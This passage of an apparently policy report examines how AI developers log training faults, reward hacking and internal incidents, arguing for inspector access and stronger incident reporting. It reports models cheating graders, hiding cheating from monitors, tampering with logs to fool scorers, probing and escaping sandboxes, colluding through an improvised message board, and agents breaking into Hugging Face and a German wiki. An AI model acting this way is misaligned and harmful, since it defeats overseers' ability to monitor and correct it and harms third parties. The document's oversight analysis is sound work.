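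Other faults deserve more attention because they can change what the model learns without stopping the run. A botched restart can skip data or use it twice. Some faulty chips return wrong numbers without crashing, so the parameters can drift while the loss looks much the same. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few items of training data are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when triggered.

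Faults that don't crash a run can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Numbat* (2026) describes an early attempt in which a model got stuck at about a fifth of its target score for 43 passes through the data before a person noticed. The loss was still falling. Three parts of the code, each plausible by itself, had combined to freeze the training.

In reinforcement learning, a fault in the scorer affects the model's behavior most directly. A flawed scorer can reward cheating without producing an error message, and it can also read something the developer did not intend as input.

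### Reasoning graded by accident

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a fault of this last kind. During the training of several recent models, some of the language models it used to grade transcripts had been able to see the chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI had warned developers about this, in a passage quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *The Most Forbidden Technique*: "We recommend against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs". Such pressure can teach a model to hide its plans to cheat, which would mislead an inspector who later reads its reasoning.

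OpenAI found the mistake after it built software to detect graded reasoning and ran it over previous training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the attempts that GPT-5.4 Thinking made in training. OpenAI could therefore find the fault from stored records, even though, as far as is publicly known, no engineer had written it down during the run. A log of crashes and loss spikes probably would not have shown it.

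The company then looked for damage. As far as it could measure, the graders gave much the same scores whether or not they saw the reasoning. Its test of how well a monitor can detect misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought also gave about the same results throughout the affected stages. OpenAI reran the training of a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on this test, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

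Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and judged that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused about releasing the models. The remaining worry is an effect too small for these tests to detect. If 0.1 percent of the affected transcripts mentioned a goal of gaining power, and the grader marked down only those, that would be 15 in every million attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently in error). Over a long enough run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its results on OpenAI's test. The reviewer tentatively estimated a 3 percent chance that the training had suppressed some kind of concerning reasoning.

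Whether 15 in a million is enough depends partly on how many attempts the run contained, and OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Its staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They answered the reviewer's most important questions by adding to the post, but the reviewer still thought it would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting its evidence. An inspector bound by confidentiality could see how much training OpenAI did and at least do the calculation, which is a good argument for access to the files on the bank model.

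Anthropic had already disclosed the same kind of mistake. About 8 percent of training attempts for its model Claude Mythos Preview had exposed the chain of thought to the scoring process, and the error had gone unnoticed long enough to affect two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error near the end of Opus 4.6's training had exposed under 0.01 percent of that model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticized the company for this and praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. Until OpenAI later made its own disclosure, specialists who follow both companies closely had been unable to tell from outside that its training had the same fault.

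Redwood Research argues that Anthropic would probably have caught the larger error by reading 100 random samples of what its scorers received, provided the reader knew what to look for. The arithmetic supports this, since a random draw of 100 would miss a fault that affects 8 percent of samples only about once in 4,000 tries. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5 percent, it would miss the fault 22 percent of the time, and at 0.01 percent, 99 percent of the time. Spot checks by a person can therefore find common faults with little effort, but rare ones need software that checks every attempt. For one such check, Redwood suggests altering only the chain of thought in a transcript and seeing whether the score changes.

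Faults of this kind may also pass from one model to another. Developers sometimes train a new model on text written by an older one, and the new model may learn to leave things out of its reasoning as the older one did. An inspector would then need the fault records of earlier models too, even if nothing went wrong in the latest run.

### How to find out whether the logs exist

An embedded assessor could test whether a closed developer keeps logs comparable to Meta's. They could choose a finished run, ask for a list of every restart and settings change during, say, two weeks of it, and compare the engineers' notes with the job scheduler's records and the configuration files. Any restarts or changes without a note would give some idea of how much goes unrecorded.

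The cases in which graders saw the chain of thought would be a harder test. The assessor could ask OpenAI or Anthropic for the change that first exposed the chain of thought to a grader, and for the earliest message that mentioned it. If an engineer had mentioned it months before the company acted, the record existed but the right people did not read it. If nobody had, the company would need better automatic checks more than better notes. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to ask for these records.

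## Is reward hacking recorded while training is under way?

Developers catch some reward hacking while a model is still training, but the most detailed figures they have published come from searches they made afterwards. They could not have detected the hacking from scores alone, because a model that cheats successfully gets the same score as one that does the task properly.

### How training reinforces a cheat

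In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times. Software scores each attempt and subtracts the group's average from each score. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model tries a programming task eight times. Seven honest attempts fail and score 0, and in the eighth the model overwrites the test file and scores 1. Each score is compared with the average, 0.125, so the cheating attempt counts as +0.875 and each honest attempt as −0.125. Training then makes the whole cheating attempt more likely, including the reasoning that led up to it. After enough tasks like this one, cheating may become the model's usual approach. If all eight attempts had failed, each score would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

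A cheat therefore has to occur at least once before training can reinforce it. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being a cheat, a group of 8 attempts has about an 8 percent chance of containing one, and a group of 64 about 47 percent. This may be why *SimHack* (2026), which presents a way to predict when a model will start cheating, finds that cheating starts earlier when there are more attempts per task. The timing also depends on luck and on the order of the tasks, and putting easy tasks before hard ones makes the problem worse.

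Cheating can spread quickly once it starts. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which a model learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 training steps and then cheated 79 percent of the time.

Training can reinforce harmless quirks in the same way. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) recounts that OpenAI built a scorer to give its model a "nerdy" personality, and that the scorer happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained newer models on that model's replies, and they learned to mention goblins too. Anyone who used the models could see this, whereas a shortcut in a long programming task is much easier to miss.

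### What the scores leave out

OpenAI found a clear example of reward hacking in its own training data. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It gained access to the hidden copy, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. In a log of scores, this would look like excellent work.

Cheating can account for much of a good benchmark result. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. According to Rogero, the reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

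Recording each part of a score separately sometimes reveals reward hacking that the total hides. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a model that wrote short biographies and appeared to do well by its total score. Its detail score had risen from 0.30 to 0.96, while its correctness score had fallen from 0.23 to 0.11. The model was padding its biographies with exact dates, names of institutions and invented examples, since each one counted as a specific claim. A developer who stored only the total would have seen no sign of this. Many programming tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so they have no separate parts to record.

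### Finding and counting cheats

The simplest method is for people to read samples of the model's output. A small random sample will usually reveal a common fault but miss a rare one, as with the graders that saw the chain of thought.

Developers also use automatic monitors, often other AI models, to read the chain of thought and flag signs of cheating. This works partly because models can be very open about cheating. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model that planned a way around its tests during training and concluded, "Let's hack." But in one benchmark of reward hacking that Rogero cites, only 72 percent of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have had little evidence of cheating in the other 28 percent, so it needs access to the model's actions as well. *HACKTRACE* (2026) instead looks for cheating in the model's internal activity while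 it writes code.

The number of alerts is not the number of cheats. Suppose that 1 attempt in 1,000 is a cheat, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of cheats but also flags 1 percent of honest attempts. In a million attempts it will flag 900 cheats and 9,990 honest attempts, or about eleven false alarms for every cheat. The true rate of cheating, p, is

p = (f − a) / (c − a)

where f is the share of all attempts that the monitor flags, a is the share of honest attempts it flags by mistake, and c is the share of cheats it catches. People have to estimate a and c by checking a sample by hand. Both can change when the developer updates the monitor, so a jump in alerts may only mean that the monitor has improved. An inspector would need to know which version of the monitor produced each count and how well that version did in tests.

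Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also begin to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed alerts about flawed environments, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening its rules for dismissing alerts.

Counting gets harder still if the developer also uses the monitor as a penalty, because the model may learn to hide its cheating. *HACKTRACE* reports that a model evaded a penalty triggered by particular words, but that a penalty based on the model's internal activity held up better. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that two monitors used to guide training could still recognize nearly all of a fixed set of cheating responses afterwards. The researchers supplied those responses,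 so the test did not measure whether the monitors would catch cheating that the newly trained models came up with themselves.

When a monitor affects the reward, a drop in alerts may mean that the model is cheating less or that it is hiding it better. A second monitor with no influence on training would give a more reliable count. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* plots the rate of cheating at every training step for three repetitions of each experiment. No developer is known to have given an outsider such a record for a commercial model.

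### OpenAI's search of old training runs

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of stored attempts from its old runs. These searches were better than earlier ones at finding this kind of behavior, partly because staff now knew what to look for.

They found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that users often want the model to find a shortcut, so it can be hard to say what counts as cheating. Two developers could report very different rates because they defined cheating differently.

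The models had also learned to probe the computer systems around them, especially when their intended tools were missing or broken. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI's chart for part of one run shows this kind of probing becoming more frequent.

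The total number of incidents of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level, which hid the rise in severe cases mentioned earlier, such as agents passing each other data they were not meant to share. A useful record therefore has to grade incidents by severity as well as count them.

OpenAI drew all of these curves afterwards. Applying the same search to a whole run makes the early and late figures comparable, whereas alerts raised at the time might have come from several versions of a monitor. But the curves do not show that anyone at OpenAI could see the trend while the models were training. They also depend heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. If a model began to describe its probing more openly, the measured rate could rise even if its behavior had not changed. Outsiders have not checked the curves, since Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behavior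 arose in training.

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored chains of thought mainly where its staff used models for coding, and less in research workloads. It has since extended the monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. OpenAI believes the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But someone would still have had to act on the alert, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* recounts several earlier warnings that did not lead the company to stop the agents.

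### Lists of broken tasks

Some tasks can't be solved honestly, because a file is missing or a tool doesn't work. Every honest attempt at such a task scores 0, so training can reinforce only successful cheating. A list of these tasks is a useful record even if it doesn't describe any model's behavior.

OpenAI accidentally gave its models impossible tasks. On May 8, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says it is difficult at this scale to ensure every problem can be solved in the intended way.

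The same problem affected ExploitGym, the test that the models were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. It gives an agent a known software flaw to turn into a working attack. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

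A developer can compile a list like this from old scores without reading any transcripts. OpenAI could not have learned from it that agents were going to attack another company, but could have seen which agents had the most reason to look for a way around their task. Sorting scores by task could also show when a model suddenly passes a task that every model had failed for months, and somebody should read that transcript. OpenAI presents the figure of 198 as a result of its investigation, so it is unclear whether anyone had such a list in July.

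A task that no model has solved may be hard rather than impossible. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and software in May, with the target programs' usual defenses switched off and a limit of two hours per task. The best combination solved 157 tasks. Even if no two combinations had solved the same task, at least 529 would have remained unsolved. OpenAI's much shorter list a few months later suggests that many of those were possible, at least for stronger models with more time. A list of unsolved tasks should therefore include the date and the models that had tried them.

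The benchmark's developers estimated in an email that 60 to 70 percent of the tasks could be solved with the defenses off, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*. The other 30 to 40 percent, or about 270 to 360 tasks, would be impossible even then, and more would be impossible with the defenses on.

This is well above 198, which is odd because an impossible task should stay unsolved. The developers may have been too pessimistic, or models may have got some of the correct answers by cheating. Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if nobody can attack the target through the specified flaw, but OpenAI's scorer, as noted earlier, apparently did not check for other routes. Wang and colleagues' original did, using an AI judge that read the agent's transcript. Without this check, one successful cheat is enough to remove a broken task from the list of unsolved ones. Experts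 could find out how often this happened by reading the successful transcripts for solved tasks that they believe are impossible.

Anthropic now asks outside organizations that run security tests on its models to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable in principle.

### What developers have disclosed about training

Anthropic has published the clearest case of a developer noticing reward hacking during a run. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had also found that it could earn a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this, losing three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing.

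Anthropic noticed only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was prone to reward hacking. It then expanded its monitoring from a handful of automatic classifiers to a review of every environment before and during a run. By the spring of 2026 it was producing new environments faster than it could check them, and in April it stopped all changes to environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use. The problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and wrong settings, so that figure doesn't measure how often the model cheated. Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training, which should have left a dated record for each one.

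Other evidence also suggests that Anthropic keeps a list of its faulty environments. To study how cheating in training affects a model, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, collected 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. Monitoring had caught models exploiting some of these in real training runs, and reviewers had found the weaknesses in others.

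Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's pre-release tests, includes another case. Some training environments in which the model operated a computer had accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. The company checked all its environments of this type and removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

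The card also states that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheats in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent Anthropic model. Anthropic must have measured several models to make that comparison, but it could have done so after the training runs. Anthropic also had an earlier model compare a draft of the card with internal files, and that model's published review mentions "training-run readouts" and "incident escalations". These sound like records made during training, but the review does not describe what they contain or how often staff write them.

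In November 2025 Anthropic published research which found, according to Rogero's summary, that models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. The most successful remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that it was not disobeying anyone when it cheated. This method also lets developers keep learning which environments allow cheating, though later research found gaps in its protection.

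### If the developer patches every hack

A developer might reply that it repairs each fault as soon as it finds one, so a log would only list problems that no longer exist. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. When an engineer has little time, repairing a scorer probably does more good than counting how often a model exploited it.

But patching an environment does not change the model already trained in it. This is why Anthropic threw away three days of training in February as well as correcting the environments. To choose which checkpoint to go back to, a developer has to know roughly when the behavior began, which requires dated examples or a count over time. The date is hard to guess from the training plan, since *SimHack* found that chance affects when cheating starts.

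Tests of the finished model may not reveal what it has learned from a hack that the developer has since patched. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a model to cheat, and in simulations it then attacked computer systems to get a better score. Yet it appeared well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader or no way to gain from misbehaving, and the researchers found it very hard to detect the problem with ordinary tests. A record of how much cheating was rewarded during training would have given a tester good reason to look further.

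A patch can also lead a model to try something else. Rogero reports that when the Qwen Team, a Chinese AI developer, blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. A list of patches would show these as two separate faults. With a count of all attempts to cheat, an inspector could see whether the first patch had made any difference.

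A developer that keeps its transcripts can count instances of reward hacking later with better tools, as OpenAI did. That may be good enough for an inspector judging a finished model, but it doesn't help staff decide whether to stop a run that is still going.

### Dates that would settle the question

An inspector could choose one finished training run and ask for every alert about reward hacking, with the time the software created it, the version of the monitor, and what the staff did next. The inspector could then tell from the creation times whether the developer recorded reward hacking during the run or only in a later search.

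At OpenAI, the inspector could ask when a person or a monitor first flagged the agent that copied the software library, and whether anyone had marked the spreadsheet task as broken before July. At Anthropic, the inspector would do best to start with the first message about the notes to "the reviewer" and any count of cheating from the three days of training that the company discarded. Anthropic could also show how many runs had used each environment before the company flagged it in April.

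The inspector should also ask for the alerts that reviewers dismissed. Anthropic knows that some of them were correct, and rereading a random hundred would give a reasonable estimate of how many.

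## Is odd behavior inside the company logged as an incident?

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI mentions opening a formal security incident only for the last of these, and the leaders of incident response still did not realize that the agents had been exchanging messages. California's incident-reporting law did not clearly require the company to tell the state about any of it.

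### The break-in

The agents taking the ExploitGym test had no permission to use the open internet, but they gained access on July 8 and searched for material about the test. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents ran on HPIM, which only a few OpenAI staff had used. Others ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

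The agents cooperated through a message board they had improvised by leaving notes on the internal server that supplied their software packages. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack.

### Three warnings

The first note dates from May 12, when an agent in training asked other agents to upload a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report covers these observations in one sentence. OpenAI has not named the team, said whether anyone recorded the observations, or described any response.

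The team may not have thought of this as a security problem. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the server, which was all they needed to post notes. That explanation is less convincing for the internet access, which was unauthorized.

On June 27 security software automatically flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI has not published their reasoning. One plausible explanation is that they took the traffic for a normal part of the test, since ExploitGym asks models to hack.

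The agents' heavy use of the server made it fail late on July 4. Responders looked into the outage and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5. They found an unauthorized account and changes to the server's settings, which meant someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, saved its storage and canceled the agents' login. A rebuilt server was running less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

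This response would have been quick and competent against a human intruder, but the intruder was the model under test, and OpenAI started it again. At 00:06 UTC on July 8 the agents were back on the internet, and later that day they had a new message board. HPIM had trained during the weeks when agents were using the old board, and OpenAI thinks behavior reinforced in training probably made the agents more likely to think of using one.

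OpenAI says that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Their finding may never have reached the leaders, or it may have reached them as a minor detail of a closed alert. OpenAI's wording allows for either. An inspector could find out which happened from the June 27 ticket, if there was one, and its list of recipients.

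### How OpenAI found out

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. As far as OpenAI's account shows, neither company suspected a connection.

The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after the break-in had ended. Security software had noticed unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents were gaining control of parts of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it discovered the break-in while investigating something else. It might have taken much longer if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert.

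On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies recognized the link once they compared their evidence, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

OpenAI's records of its own models were also incomplete. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with HPIM's model family had stopped, but on July 29 they found another checkpoint from the family still in use.

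Nearly everything known about these warnings comes from OpenAI. METR (2026) says the outside investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how the company investigated. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. More may come out through the courts, since Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

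### Neither safety nor security

OpenAI explains that the agents' behavior did not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Security staff usually look for intruders and software vulnerabilities, while safety staff usually worry about what a model might help a user do or what it could do after release. A model that leaves a note for another model during a test is not obviously a matter for either group. OpenAI adds that recognizing such behavior can require people from several specialist teams, including those who study alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and those who run the later stages of training.

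OpenAI also had little monitoring of research workloads such as these tests, because its software for reading chains of thought mostly covered internal coding. The alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came from tools that monitored networks, accounts and servers. Such tools can detect a strange connection or a crashed machine, but not an agent's stated reason for causing it. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on transcripts of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

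The explanation about categories accounts well for the failure to follow up on the agents' cooperation, but less well for the unauthorized internet access in May, which is an ordinary security violation, or for July 5, when responders opened a security incident and still missed the most important fact about it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* mentions that OpenAI had also paused another unreleased model for similar behavior, after it got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. So some staff knew how to handle such a case, but the company seems to have had no rule requiring everyone to handle it that way.

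### The promised rules

OpenAI says it is adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this will change. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for OpenAI's framework for reporting serious incidents and found no public information, according to its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

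Under the new protocol, certain behaviors will require staff to escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. OpenAI gives three examples:

- a model tries to get around a boundary
- agents coordinate without permission, whether within one run or across several
- a model gets around another organization's security controls

The protocol will cover employees' observations as well as automatic alerts. It will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected companies or approve a restart. The most severe alerts already page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

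These rules would probably have made a difference on June 27. The on-call staff had to decide whether the evidence was bad enough to stop a run. The new rule for severe alerts would have required them to stop it unless they could show that nothing was wrong, and they had just confirmed that something was. The team that noticed the board in May would have had somewhere to report it. On July 5, the person responsible for approving a restart might at least have asked what the agents had been doing on the server.

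What reaches senior staff depends largely on the severity levels, which OpenAI was still working out when it published its report in August. Agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during training, and if senior staff were told of every attempt, they would soon stop reading the reports. If they were told only of successful break-ins, the message board would again look unimportant.

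### A second case, from outside

The new category got an early test on September 4, when Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website, a small wiki for programmers, and used it as a bulletin board. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) puts the number of edits at 15,000 to 18,000 over three months, or about 160 to 200 a day, while a moderator tried to remove them.

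OpenAI called this a "misalignment incident", so by then the company had a name for such events. Seetharaman and Satter write that OpenAI officials had known about the case for weeks, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*, notes that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had published. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages or shared data.

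An inspector could use cases like these to test a developer's incident log, by checking whether it includes each incident that outsiders discovered. If many were missing, the log would be a poor guide to everything else the models had done.

### METR's count of 44

Other developers have had similar trouble, though the number of recorded cases depends heavily on who was willing to describe them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR compiled the list for its Frontier Risk Report of February and March 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It adds new cases as it finds them.

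The breakdown adds up to 44:

| Where the incident came from | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that the companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Shared privately by participating companies, without names | 2 |

The companies therefore supplied only two incidents directly, under 5 percent of the total. Another 24 came from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. These incidents were presumably first recorded internally in some form, and METR believes most of them happened during real use. None of the public cases came from Google or Meta, although either could have supplied the anonymous ones.

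Anthropic has seven times as many cases as OpenAI because its long system cards describe more cases in enough detail for METR to include them, not because its models misbehave seven times as often. Thirteen of Anthropic's 21 cases involve a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's own tests also produced far more than the 18 cases it included. It found over 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and chose the most interesting after a quick review.

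The companies shared few incidents privately, perhaps because they keep few records of this sort, because they withheld them, or because METR did not ask for complete lists. The terms of the exercise make it hard to tell. METR let each company withdraw without public notice and redact or anonymize information about itself. METR also says that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment. It cannot rule out much more severe incidents that the companies failed to report or never noticed.

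In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five of them it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if a company had applied it.

METR has since called on companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. With a systematic log, METR could report a rate, such as incidents per million agent runs, instead of its 44 examples.

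### What California makes reportable

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database of AI laws, counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

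- unauthorized access to a model's parameters, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

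A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in any of the events at OpenAI, and the damage at Hugging Face was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies that clause to the July break-in and concludes that the law arguably did not require a report. New York and Illinois define the term in the same way, so the conclusion would be the same under their laws.

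The table applies the deception clause to each warning as well as to the break-in. All three conditions have to hold at once.

| Event | Deception against OpenAI's controls? | Outside a test designed to elicit it? | Materially increased catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: team sees the message board | OpenAI describes none | Probably, since the board began in training | Doubtful |
| June 27: staff trace an alert to a test | Unclear from OpenAI's account | Arguably | Arguable, but staff saw no need to stop |
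| July 5: staff find unauthorized control of a server | Possibly | Arguably | Arguable |
| July 11–13: break-in at Hugging Face | Agents tried to fool the automatic scorer | Arguably | Disputed |
| July 19: agents take over parts of OpenAI's systems | Possibly | Arguably | Stronger, but untested |

The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking against an assigned target, so Arnold and Llerena think the condition about evaluations is arguably met. KQED described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

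The evidence of deception has become stronger since July, when they noted that public reporting did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs or message logs to keep the scorer from noticing how they had got an answer. None of the observed attempts changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read, and the company found little sign that the models meant to mislead people. Lawyers could still dispute whether a failed attempt to fool a scorer counts as using deception "to subvert" controls.

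The last condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena note that the break-in caused limited financial loss and fell far short of an event that kills 50 people. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control, and the agents did both. The July 19 events may be the better case, because Axios reports that the agents could by then read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

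The state has taken the narrower view. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI published its findings about the scorer 16 days later. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

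### What a report would have achieved

Even if the law had covered every warning, with a 15-day deadline only the May warning would certainly have reached the state in time. A report on that late-May observation, which OpenAI's staff treated as the least important of the warnings, would have been due around June 10, a month before the break-in. A report on the June 27 alert would have been due on July 12, during the break-in, and one on the July 5 incident on July 20, the day OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face.

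The state would not have learned much from a report, either. A report only has to include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, so Hugging Face could not have requested a copy. The public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the office does not have to review them.

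Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries might reveal a pattern that no single incident report would. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to assess less carefully when a duty to report depends on an assessment that has no minimum standard.

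They also object that SB 53 asks for the conclusion of an investigation before the state can start one, since deciding whether a model was deceptive often takes more information. They propose that companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior or security failures. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draw up new safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the remaining tasks.

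The rule on banks' suspicious activity reports is closer to what Arnold and Llerena want, because a bank does not have to wait for proof or a loss. A similar rule for AI would probably have covered the June 27 alert. It would also produce many reports, since METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and a developer runs far more agents than METR does. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine most events into periodic, anonymized reports and report only the most severe ones immediately.

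## Are red-team and evaluation transcripts read?

Developers and outside testers store far more test transcripts than people can read. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that records it had held for up to seven months showed its models breaking into other organizations' systems.

### What a test record contains

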